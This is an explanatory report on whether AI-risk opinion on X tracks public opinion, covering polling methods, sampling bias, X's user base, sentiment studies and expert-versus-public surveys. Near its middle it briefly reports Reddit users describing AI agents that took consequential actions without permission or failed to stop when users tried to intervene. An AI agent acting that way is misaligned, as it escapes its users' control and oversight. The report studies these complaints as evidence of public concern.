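# Does opinion about AI risk among technologists on X predict what the public thinks?

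## What would it mean for opinion on X to predict public opinion?

Much of the argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) takes place on X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023. People who build AI systems post there, as do investors, researchers, journalists and campaigners, and anyone can read their posts within seconds. A survey takes longer and costs money, so people may use the posts as a substitute for measuring public opinion directly.

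People are most tempted to treat X as a guide to public opinion just after an event. Suppose a company releases a new AI model and angry posts about it dominate X for three days. A campaigner has to decide whether to launch a petition that week. A journalist wants to know whether the public is alarmed. A legislator who already believes in the danger may wonder whether voters would back a law. One such legislator was Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament. When the activist group PauseAI met her in Brussels, she agreed with its stance but asked for more public support, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*.

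Journalists have often judged public opinion from their own social media feeds. In *Watching the Democratic debate tonight*, McGregor (2019) analyzed 385 news stories that used social media to report public opinion during the 2016 US presidential election, and interviewed 18 journalists who wrote such stories. Nearly three quarters of the stories used posts or counts of posts to show which candidate was ahead or behind. Many of the journalists said they began with a theory and then looked for posts to illustrate it, in feeds made up largely of other journalists. Because McGregor picked only stories that used social media this way, the figures don't show how common the practice was across the press. In *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, McGregor found the same practice among campaign staff in interviews with 13 professionals who worked on that election.

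Journalists may be swayed by tweets even when they know that polls are more representative. In *From the Streets to the Tweets*, Beckers and Strikovic (2026) describe an experiment with 143 political journalists in Flanders. The journalists rated opinion polls as more representative than references to opinion on Twitter, but a selection of citizens' tweets influenced their own estimates of public opinion more than any other kind of evidence did, especially on soft news topics.

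### AI risk and the idea of a pause

"AI risk" covers several dangers. One is misuse, where people use AI to do harm, for instance by designing a biological or chemical weapon. Another is job loss. The term also covers loss of control, where AI systems act in ways that humans can no longer correct or stop, and extinction risk, where AI could kill all or nearly all humans. People can worry about one of these without worrying about the others. A warehouse worker may fear losing a job but find extinction implausible, while an engineer may think the reverse, so intense discussion on X about one danger is weak evidence of what voters think about another.

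Several of these fears came together in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that brought the idea of a pause to the public in March of that year. The institute is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped found. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During that time the laboratories and outside experts were to agree on safety rules, and if the companies would not stop, governments were to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, among them Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. The list was imprecise, since the organizers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that someone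 had maliciously added names of people who never signed.

According to the same document, the institute wanted only the handful of companies able to train the very largest models to pause temporarily. It did not want to halt all AI research or take existing products off the market. Some people who feared AI more thought this far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the problem.

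A pause is a halt to the development of more powerful AI systems until some condition is met, and campaigners differ over the condition. PauseAI is an international volunteer movement that seeks a global treaty. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The proposal in PauseAI (2024) would stop training of the most powerful systems until developers know how to build them safely and governments can keep them under democratic control. PauseAI US is a separate organization whose founder, Holly Elmore, lobbies and protests for a pause in the United States. In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she defined a pause as indefinite and global. She and the host, Michaël Trazzi, also disagreed about how much opinion on Twitter matters. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered a nationwide demonstration in October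 2026 whose participants demanded a "freeze" instead.

These differences matter when comparing X with polls. A respondent who supports a six-month halt by a few companies does not necessarily support an indefinite halt under a treaty, and a post that reads "pause AI" could mean either.

### Level, salience and change

"Does X predict public opinion?" runs together at least three questions, and it helps to pull them apart.

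Level is the share of people who hold a view at a given moment. Opinion on X would predict the level of public opinion if, for example, the share of X users who post in favor of a pause in AI development were close to the share of voters who favor one.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Posts on X would predict salience if, in a month when users posted more about AI than about inflation or immigration, voters also ranked AI as more important than either.

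One test is whether opinion on X and public opinion change in the same direction over time. If support for a pause jumps on X in March, X passes if support in the polls rises too, but its usefulness depends on the timing. If the polls rise in May, X gave early warning, and only in this case did it *predict* anything in the strict sense. If both rise in March, X is a fast and cheap substitute for a survey. If the polls had already risen in January, a campaigner watching X learned of the change late.

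A proxy can pass one of these tests and fail another, because the things they measure can vary independently among the public. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while 72% worried about AI's effects in their daily lives only a little or not at all. An observer could therefore correctly infer the level of support from X and still badly misjudge how many votes the issue would move. Salience can also shift without much change in level, as it did with abortion in the United States. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, found no dramatic shift in views on whether abortion should be legal. But Keeter's *Polling course overview* recounts that the share of registered voters who called abortion very important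 to their vote rose from 43% in March to 56% in August, with nearly all of the rise coming from Democrats.

To be a useful guide to changes in public opinion, opinion on X should also at least predict better than assuming that nothing has changed since the last poll. That assumption will usually be about right, because public opinion on most issues is remarkably stable, in Keeter's experience. Opinion on X may improve on it more often for AI than for most subjects, since Keeter adds that events are more likely to move opinion when people are first learning about a topic.

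### How pollsters measure opinion

The political scientist V. O. Key defined public opinion as the "opinions held by private persons which governments find it prudent to heed". Much of it is never expressed in public, and pollsters measure it by choosing people and asking them all the same questions.

The most trusted way to choose people for a poll is a probability sample, in which nearly every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Pew draws home addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list and recruits one randomly chosen adult from each household. Its panel has about 10,000 members, who answer online or, if they have no internet access, by telephone. With some 260 million adults in the country, each has roughly a 1 in 26,000 chance of taking part in a typical survey. Pew turns volunteers away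 because people who ask to take part in polls are probably more interested in politics than the average American. People who post opinions on X are also volunteers, because they choose to post rather than being selected at random.

Many of the people pollsters contact refuse to take part, and those who agree differ from those who don't. Pollsters correct for this by weighting the answers. If college graduates make up too much of the sample, each graduate's answers count for less and everyone else's for more, until the sample matches the census. Pew also weights by age, sex, voter registration and party, among other things.

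Opt-in panels are cheaper. A company recruits volunteers, often for small rewards, and weights their answers to make the sample resemble the country. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,500 people from one such pool, Prolific. It modeled how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education and party, then combined the results in proportion to how many Americans of each kind there are. This method is careful, but Keeter judges opt-in surveys less accurate as a group, especially for young and Hispanic adults, partly because some respondents answer carelessly or lie about who they are. When Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. That is reason enough to double-check any startling view that an opt-in poll about extinction finds among young people.

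Question wording also changes poll results. In 1994, 55% of Americans agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, but only 36% chose that answer when another poll offered good diplomacy as the alternative. The problem is worse for posts on X, because the people posting weren't asked a question. Keeter notes that political scientists have begun to extract attitudes from social media, but that difficulties have so far kept the method from replacing surveys.

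### Why more voices do not cure a biased sample

News reports usually give a poll's margin of sampling error, which is how far the result may be from the truth only because of who happened to be sampled. By convention, pollsters set the margin so that 95 out of 100 random samples would give a result within that distance of the truth. For a view that about half the population holds, the margin is roughly one divided by the square root of the sample size, which gives 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, 1 point for 10,000 and a fifth of a point for 250,000.

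The margin of error covers only the chance variation in a random sample. It leaves out the error that arises when the people who answer differ from the people who don't, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce that error. X's enormous number of users therefore doesn't remove it.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a very large survey measured vaccination in the United States less accurately than a much smaller one. The large survey, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week from American users of the site. In May 2021 it estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one vaccine dose, when the official figure was 53% (Harvard Gazette, 2021). Over the same months, an Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people, with a panel recruited from a random sample of addresses, stayed close to the official count.

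Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, explained the failure with a formula that holds exactly for any simple average:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population, n the number of people who answered, and σ the spread of the answers across the population. The bias comes from ρ, the correlation between answering the survey and having a particular answer. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. In the Facebook survey it was only about 0.01, which a researcher would ignore in most settings. But the square root was about 32, because 250,000 people are a small fraction of the adult population, and this turned the small correlation into a 17-point error. In April 2021, the quarter of a million weekly responses therefore estimated the level about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people typically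 would.

The same calculation can be done for X with invented numbers. Suppose a million American adults post about AI, and the correlation between posting and favoring a pause is 0.02. If half the country favors a pause, an estimate based on the posts will be off by 16 points, again no better than asking ten people at random.

Weighting would not necessarily correct the estimate. The Facebook survey did not adjust for education or race, which explains part of its error, but a large Census Bureau survey adjusted for both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Weighting works when people who give their opinions resemble those of the same age, education and so on who don't. On X, people probably post about AI because they have strong views about it, which census data don't record.

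Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied on behalf of the Facebook survey that its purpose was to catch trends, which a source can do even if it gets the level wrong, as long as its bias stays the same or drifts slowly. A bathroom scale that reads five pounds heavy still shows a gain of ten. They had good evidence that the survey tracked trends. The share of respondents who knew someone sick in their community rose and fell with official case counts for much of the pandemic, though the match weakened for a time in the winter. Within each state, the survey's vaccination figures also followed the official ones closely over time. This second result is weaker evidence, because the share of people who have ever had a vaccine dose can hardly go down, so any survey that kept rising would have matched it. Bradley and colleagues also showed that the survey's error grew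 from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey correctly showed that vaccination was rising but not how fast.

Posts on X are a weaker guide to public opinion than that survey was. The Delphi Group invited a new random sample of Facebook users every day and could ask each sample the same question. X users choose when to post, so the mix of people talking about AI can change completely when a new model comes out or a famous account starts an argument. A surge of posts about AI risk may come entirely from people who were already worried and started posting in the same week, without anyone having changed their mind.

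Bradley and colleagues could calculate the Facebook survey's error because health officials count vaccinations, but no agency counts opinions about AI. We can only compare X with other surveys, which have errors of their own, although Keeter reports that well-weighted polls on issues have a good record. One good poll is enough to check whether X matches the level of public opinion. Checking whether it predicts change requires a series of polls that repeat the same question before and after the storm.

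## Who posts about AI on X, and do their posts match surveys?

The posts about AI that journalists and campaigners see on X come from a small share of adults. Most adults don't use X, and most users rarely post. Only some of those who post write about AI, and other users and X's ranking system spread only a small part of what they write. The people who remain after each step may hold different views from those who don't.

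### Who uses X

Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, put the share of US adults who ever use X at 21%. Only 10% of adults visited it daily. The share who ever use it had slipped to 18% by the first half of 2026, when Pew Research Center asked 5,511 adults the same question. Use varies a good deal between groups:

| Group of US adults | Share who ever use X, 2026 |
|---|---|
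| Ages 18–29 | 31% |
| Ages 30–49 | 20% |
| Ages 50–64 | 17% |
| Ages 65 and over | 7% |
| Men | 23% |
| Women | 14% |
| High school or less | 14% |
| Some college | 20% |
| College graduates | 22% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 20% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 19% |

These figures show what share of each group uses X. Combining them with population figures gives a rough estimate of the makeup of X's American users. About 60% are men. About a third are under 30, compared with a fifth of all adults. Fewer than one in ten are 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of adults.

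The party balance among X's users keeps shifting. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used the site. By 2025, 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats did, and a year later the two parties were about level. Posts from 2023 and 2025 therefore come from different mixes of users.

Verasight's *Fewer than four in ten Americans use X* gives a figure of 38%, 17 points higher than Pew's. Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, a few weeks after Pew finished its own survey, and both asked whether people ever use the site. The margin of error is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

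The most likely explanation is how the two pollsters found their respondents. Pew's contractor mailed invitations containing cash to 18,800 randomly chosen households, and later sent a paper questionnaire to those that hadn't answered online. Nearly half of the 5,022 respondents filled in the paper version, so people who are seldom online could easily take part. Verasight uses a standing panel, and recruited some members through random mailings and text messages and others through online targeting. People recruited online probably spend more time on sites like X. Verasight weights its answers by age, sex, race, income, education, region and whether people live in a metropolitan area, which doesn't directly correct for time spent online.

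Careless answers may raise the figure a little, but not enough to explain the gap. If 21% of adults really used X, nearly 60% of respondents would have to pick yes or no at random to produce 38%. Pew's figure is more reliable. The gap is also a reason for caution about polls on AI, because a panel with too many X users will tend to agree with opinion on X more than the country does.

### Who writes the posts

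Most people who use X barely post. Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, surveyed 2,791 American users who let the researchers look at their accounts. The most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. The typical user in that group tweeted 138 times a month, compared with twice a month for the typical user in the other 90%. According to Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, the most active quarter of users wrote 97% of tweets in the summer of 2021, and the typical user in the other three quarters wrote none.

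The newest study of this kind, Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site in the Elon Musk era* (2023), covers the months after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. It followed users' accounts until April 2023 and found that 20% of users had written 98% of the tweets. Because the three studies used different cut-offs, they don't show whether posting became more concentrated. Newer figures are hard to find, probably in part because later in 2023 Twitter shut down the data access that researchers relied on.

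An invented example shows how far posts can differ from public opinion when a few users write most of them. Suppose that 210 of 1,000 adults use X, and 21 of those users write 80% of the posts. Suppose also that 60% of the 21 want a pause in AI development, compared with 30% of everyone else, and that people's posts match their views.

- **Posts:** The 21 heavy posters contribute 0.8 × 60% = 48% and the other users 0.2 × 30% = 6%, so 54% of posts favor a pause.
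- **Users:** About 13 of the 21 heavy posters and 57 of the other 189 users want a pause, which is 33% of users.
- **Adults:** About 13 of the 21 and 294 of the other 979 adults want one, which is about 31%.

Fewer than a third of people in the population want a pause, but a reader of X would see majority support for one solely because of 21 people.

Real heavy posters have not always differed this much from other users. In Wojcik and Hughes's data, 70% of the most active tenth of users thought immigrants strengthen the United States, compared with 65% of other users, 66% of all users and 57% of the public. Applying the example's arithmetic to these numbers suggests that about 69% of tweets would have come from people with that view. About nine points of the 12-point gap between tweets and the public came from who used Twitter, and only three from who tweeted most. Heavy and light users gave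 identical answers on whether Black Americans are treated less fairly than white Americans.

However, 42% of heavy users had tweeted about politics in the previous month, compared with 13% of other users. So the people who dominate a political subject on X may not be extreme, but they may not resemble the average user either, because they chose to write about it.

The party balance among people who post about politics on X can also swing much more than the national vote. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) weighted X users in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey with a probability sample, by how often they said they posted about politics. By this measure, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points in 2020 and Republican voters led slightly in 2024, a swing of about 50 points. The national popular vote swung by about 6 points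 over the same period.

Törnberg relied on people's own reports of how often they posted, so the size of the swing is approximate. But most of it can't reflect voters changing their minds, because Democrats kept visiting the site but posted much less. Törnberg also found that the people who posted most about politics had the widest gap between their feelings towards the two parties. If a view on AI is more common in one party, its share of posts on X could rise or fall a lot without anyone changing their mind.

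### Who posts about AI, and which posts spread

At one time, most people who posted about AI worked in the industry. For *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) collected about 200,000 tweets with AI-related hashtags from February 2017, written by some 33,000 users. The most common jobs in those users' profiles included manager, entrepreneur, consultant, founder and developer.

Many more people began posting about AI after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, gathered English tweets about tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney from January 2019 to March 2023. After cleaning, they had about 3 million tweets from 1.1 million users. They searched profiles for 30 common occupations and compared each occupation's share of these users with its share of people tweeting about any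 topic. Nearly every occupation was overrepresented, including lawyers, teachers and salespeople. Only streamers, who broadcast themselves live online, were underrepresented. The occupations were varied, but people whose profiles mentioned none of them must have been underrepresented, including those who were retired or out of work and those who didn't advertise a job online.

Bots write some of the posts about AI. Miyazaki and colleagues ran a bot detector on accounts with more than five tweets in their collection and removed 13,315 accounts. These were under 1% of all the accounts but had written about 870,000 tweets, roughly a sixth of all those retrieved.

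Reposting narrows the range of voices further. Li, Mandaloju and Chen (2025), in *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries*, collected 112,046 English posts on X about AI and libraries from November 2022 to November 2024. Of these, 73% were reposts, and the 82,000 reposts contained only 4,700 different messages. The researchers kept the reposts to show the conversation as it unfolds on X. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe what readers see, but it counts a popular message many times.

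Most posts spread very little. In its 2021 study, Pew Research Center found that a typical user in the most active quarter received about 37 likes and one retweet a month across all their posts. Someone who posts constantly may therefore have almost no readers. Widely shared posts come from the exceptions, so they may not represent the views even of people who post often.

### How posts about AI compare with surveys

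Most researchers who study posts about AI use sentiment analysis, in which software scores how positive or negative the wording is. On this measure, posts about AI have often looked positive when survey responses from the same period did not.

In their 2017 study, Manikonda and Kambhampati compared how often the general users and 9,851 people they classed as AI experts used words that express positive and negative emotion. They found the experts by starting from a list of 100 known ones and working outwards through the accounts those people followed. The experts used more emotional language of both kinds, and their ratio of positive to negative was higher, about 5 to 1 compared with about 3 to 1 for the general users. The researchers' conclusion that the experts were more negative is therefore true only of the amount of negative language.

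General users tweeted most about the effect of automation on the future, the subject of 37% of their tweets. When Pew surveyed Americans about that subject in May 2017, 72% were worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs, and only 33% were enthusiastic. The comparison is loose because the tweets came from around the world and the survey covered only the United States. Still, anyone who relied on the tone of AI Twitter in 2017 would have badly underestimated how worried Americans were.

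The same contrast appeared after ChatGPT's release. Miyazaki and colleagues averaged each user's tweet scores before averaging across users, so that frequent tweeters didn't count more. They also compared each occupation's tweets about AI tools with its tweets in general, because some professions are more negative overall than others. Most occupations were more positive than usual about AI, and product managers and data scientists were among the most positive. Illustrators were the biggest exception, mainly because developers had trained image generators on artists' work without permission.

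Pew's December 2022 survey, near the end of that period, found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 15% were more excited than concerned. Most of the rest were equally concerned and excited. The Rethink Priorities estimate of 51% support for a pause, described earlier, is from April 2023, weeks after the last of the tweets.

English tweets were also a poor guide to tweets in other languages. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) examined 6.8 million tweets in 14 languages up to May 2023. Tweets about chatbots were more positive than everyday tweets only in English and French. They were far more negative in Italian, and a temporary ban on ChatGPT dominated the news in Italy that spring.

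Even within English, results depend on what researchers search for. Li and colleagues found that posts about AI in libraries were mostly negative, with surges over ethics and intellectual property, whereas Miyazaki and colleagues had found mostly positive posts about AI on the same platform. Their periods overlap by only a few months and their methods differ, but much of the disagreement probably comes from subject matter, since searching for product names finds people trying the products out, while searching for AI in libraries finds people who care about books.

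### Why liking a product is not an opinion about risk

Even with a representative sample, these comparisons could misjudge opinion about AI risk, because they measure whether posts are positive or negative about AI. Someone who happily uses ChatGPT every day may still think that companies should stop building more powerful systems, while someone who finds it useless may for that reason think the talk of danger is absurd. The first person's posts would count as positive and the second's as negative, although only the first person would support a pause.

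A tweet's wording can also mislead readers about what its author thinks of ChatGPT. Murayama and colleagues found that sentiment dropped when Italy banned ChatGPT. Some of the negative tweets may have come from critics who felt vindicated and others from enthusiasts who were furious about losing access, and a sentiment score can't distinguish between the two groups.

On Reddit, a site of topic-based discussion forums, much of the distrust of AI is about whether the product works. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) had paid annotators label a sample of posts, then used a language model to label 230,576 posts from 39 forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. About 31% expressed trust in AI, 26% distrust and 41% neither. The most common grounds for distrust were unreliability and incompetence, and the rarest was a belief that AI has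 harmful intent. One of the paper's examples of distrust is a complaint that GPT-4 had become slow and kept failing with errors.

In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. The near balance between trust and distrust on Reddit doesn't contradict this, because the two measure different things. Pessianzadeh and colleagues did find one pattern consistent with the survey. Trust outweighed distrust in posts that the model attributed to software developers, technology professionals and business leaders, but distrust was more common in posts that it attributed to the general public.

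Some posts come closer to the risks that campaigners worry about. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, a 2026 study, sorted about 151,000 Chinese social media posts by topic and stance. It found that 62% of posts about long-term and existential risk were negative, as were 83% of posts about misinformation and deepfakes. These figures measure opinion about AI risk better than general sentiment does, but they cover only people who chose to post about a danger and leave out those who have never thought about it.

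*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) records growing concern on Reddit about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. People described agents that took consequential actions without permission or didn't stop in time when users tried to intervene. These complaints are related to fears of losing control of AI, but they come from people describing problems with agents they already use. It would take a survey to learn whether people who have never used an agent share the worry.

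### Do changes in posts track changes in opinion?

Evidence is mixed on whether posts about AI show even the direction of change in public opinion, mainly because the people and topics in the sample keep changing.

Miyazaki and colleagues found that the average sentiment of tweets with general AI hashtags jumped in early 2023, after ChatGPT came out. When they split the tweets by topic, only cryptocurrency showed a sharp change. Crypto promoters had apparently taken advantage of the excitement about AI, and their upbeat posts had raised the average.

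The researchers also followed individual users, which avoids this problem. They compared people's tweets about AI in the 60 days before and after each person first mentioned one of the new tools. People tweeted about AI more often afterwards, which could have looked like growing enthusiasm, but their sentiment did not change overall. The Chinese researchers found something similar over a longer period. The mix of topics shifted, but once they accounted for topic and for how they collected the posts, they found no systematic change in stance.

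*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new chatbots, suggests that some changes in sentiment after a release fade within several weeks. An annual survey could miss such a change completely, but it's doubtful that legislators should care about one so brief.

The longest record shows posts and survey answers diverging. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Predictions about where AI was heading became much less common. Over nearly the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 50%. The researchers say this is probably because people post about what feels new or stirs strong emotions. As ChatGPT became ordinary, its users speculated about it less in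 public, but they may still have been worried.

The same habit makes strongly felt experiences look more common than they are. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 30% of the complaints on the forum involved emotional attachment to the chatbot or its use for emotional support. OpenAI had reported that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional issues. The first percentage counts complaints and the second counts messages, but they suggest that a small group with a lot at stake can write a large share of a forum's complaints.

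Yet posts also proved most useful here. Dai and colleagues showed that a monitoring method run on the forum would have detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024, but the public didn't widely discuss it until April 2025. Posts can therefore give early notice of changes among the people who write them. It is harder to detect changes in general public opinion this early, because most of the public doesn't post.

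Posts on subjects other than AI also often differ from surveys. In *Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion* (2013), Pew compared tweets with polls after eight major news events. The reaction on Twitter was much more favorable than the public's to a court ruling in support of same-sex marriage in California, but at other times it was more conservative, and it was often more negative. When the gap changes direction from event to event, an observer can't know which way to correct for it.

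### Can weighting repair the bias?

In *Twitter and Facebook are not representative of the general population* (2017), the British political scientists Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser compared users and non-users in a face-to-face survey of British voters. The users were younger, better educated and more liberal. After Mellon and Prosser took account of age, sex and education, they found no statistically significant differences in political values or behavior. If that held everywhere, researchers who knew each user's age, sex and education could adjust for the differences between users and non-users.

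American data are less encouraging. Wojcik and Hughes found that 63% of Twitter users under 50 were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 55% of all adults under 50. Among older adults, the gap was six points. Weighting by age alone would therefore have left most of the party difference in place. The party balance of X has also changed so much since then that weights from one year can be wrong the next.

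Concentration is easier to correct for, at least among people who post. In the invented example, 54% of posts favored a pause. Counting each author once, as Miyazaki and colleagues did, removes the extra weight of heavy posters. If all 210 users posted something, this would give the correct figure for users, 33%. But suppose only 50 of the 189 lighter users post. The researcher then sees 71 authors, of whom about 28, or 39%, want a pause. The remaining error comes from users who never post. Weighting posts cannot show what these users think, so a researcher who relies on it has to assume that they agree with similar people who do post.

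That assumption is weakest for posts about AI, because people probably write them out of strong views, which the census doesn't record. Profiles rarely include even basic facts. Miyazaki and colleagues had to guess occupations from keywords and couldn't identify the occupation of anyone who didn't list one.

Posts don't have to be representative to show what people argue about. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, mapped arguments about AI using 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts, newspaper articles and interviews with AI professionals. They acknowledge that the tweets don't represent all of social media, but one of the main debates they identified was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. To learn how many people are on each side, it would help to survey users and then look at what the same people post, as Wojcik and Hughes did. None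 of the studies of AI posts on X described here asked the people who wrote the posts what they thought.

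## Do technologists and the public see AI risk differently?

Surveys can compare people who work in technology with everyone else without relying on what either group posts, but the result depends on who counts as a technologist. About one in six American adults say they have worked in the technology industry at some point, and most of them have probably never trained an AI model. AI experts, who research AI or work on it professionally, are a much smaller group. Fewer still work for the companies that build the most powerful systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

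### People who have worked in technology

In February and March 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 2,177 adult US citizens how concerned they were that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) gives the results for all citizens, and YouGov separately published those for people who had ever worked in technology:

| | Concerned | Not concerned | Not sure |
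|---|---|---|---|
| Ever worked in technology | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| All adult citizens | 41% | 45% | 14% |

Technologists, meaning people who have worked in technology, were about as concerned about AI risk as the public. Among people who took a side, 46% of technologists and 48% of all citizens were concerned. The clearest difference is that fewer technologists were undecided.

The technology group has only about 350 people, made up of the 5% of respondents who worked in the industry at the time and the 11% who once had. YouGov's margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample but roughly 7 points for a group of that size, so the gaps of two points in concern and six in lack of concern could both be chance. The gap in "not sure" is less likely to be chance, because random error is smaller for answers that few people give, about 3 points here. Part of that gap may arise because men and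 college graduates, who are overrepresented in the industry, were less often unsure. But 12% of men and 11% of graduates still answered "not sure", about twice the share of technologists.

The question was also about "a technology" and didn't mention AI. A programmer thinking of AI and a retired teacher thinking of nuclear war could both have said they were very concerned, so the two groups may worry equally about extinction without worrying equally about AI.

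Some respondents who said they had worked in technology may not have. In YouGov's results, 30% of Hispanic respondents said they had, compared with 14% of white respondents. This gap is suspicious because YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and Keeter found such panels less accurate for Hispanic adults especially. False claims of having worked in technology would make any real difference between technologists and the public harder to detect.

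YouGov also asked whether a technology would ever become more intelligent than people. About a fifth of each group thought one already had, and a further 54% of technologists and 46% of all citizens thought it likely to happen eventually. That difference is only just larger than chance would produce. If it is real, technologists are somewhat more likely to expect machines more intelligent than people, but no more likely to fear that technology will cause human extinction.

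### AI experts

AI experts differ from the public much more than technologists in general do, mainly over whether AI will do any good. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked both groups many of the same questions for Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The public sample was 5,410 adults from Pew's probability panel, who answered in August 2024. There is no register of AI experts, so the researchers listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, whose subjects included research, business, policy and ethics, and looked for email addresses for those who lived in the United States. By the end of October 2024, 1,013 people had replied and confirmed that their work related to AI.

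| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
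| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because no census of AI experts exists. The figures describe only the experts who replied, and those with a low opinion of AI may have been more or less likely to reply. Still, this bias would have to be very large to produce gaps of 40 or 50 points.

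On some questions, the experts were as pessimistic as the public or more so. 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and only about one in ten people in each group thought AI would be good for elections. The two groups also gave nearly the same answers on control and regulation. This matters to campaigners because people can be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to do more to regulate it.

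Experts overestimated how much other people use AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day. Only 27% of adults said they did. Some adults may use AI without noticing, but a gap this wide suggests experts think other people's lives are more like their own than they really are.

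In one survey, the German public also thought it more likely than AI experts did that "AI will destroy humanity" and that humans would no longer be able to control it. The survey, reported in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,100 members of the public in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, about two thirds of whom were German. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating for personal risk was 35 among the public and 19 among the experts. For usefulness, it was −5 among the public and 15 among the experts.

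The two groups also weighed risk differently. Brauner and colleagues estimated how strongly people's ratings of AI's risks and benefits predicted their overall opinion of it. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks among experts, and about twice as much among the public. So an expert and a layperson who agreed about the risks could still have different overall opinions of AI.

The expert sample is weak, though. Brauner and colleagues recruited partly through their own academic contacts and asked people to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 experts, 11 described their knowledge of AI as basic. The experts also answered in English and the public in German, so small differences in meaning could have affected the ratings.

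### What AI researchers think about extinction

The best-known figures on what AI researchers think about extinction come from October 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

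Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey leaned towards alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that AI Impacts, the organization behind it, focuses on existential risk, and that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could see the future. They took a different approach in the summer of 2024. They emailed about 100,000 authors of AI papers, analyzed 4,260 responses and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The figure for existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

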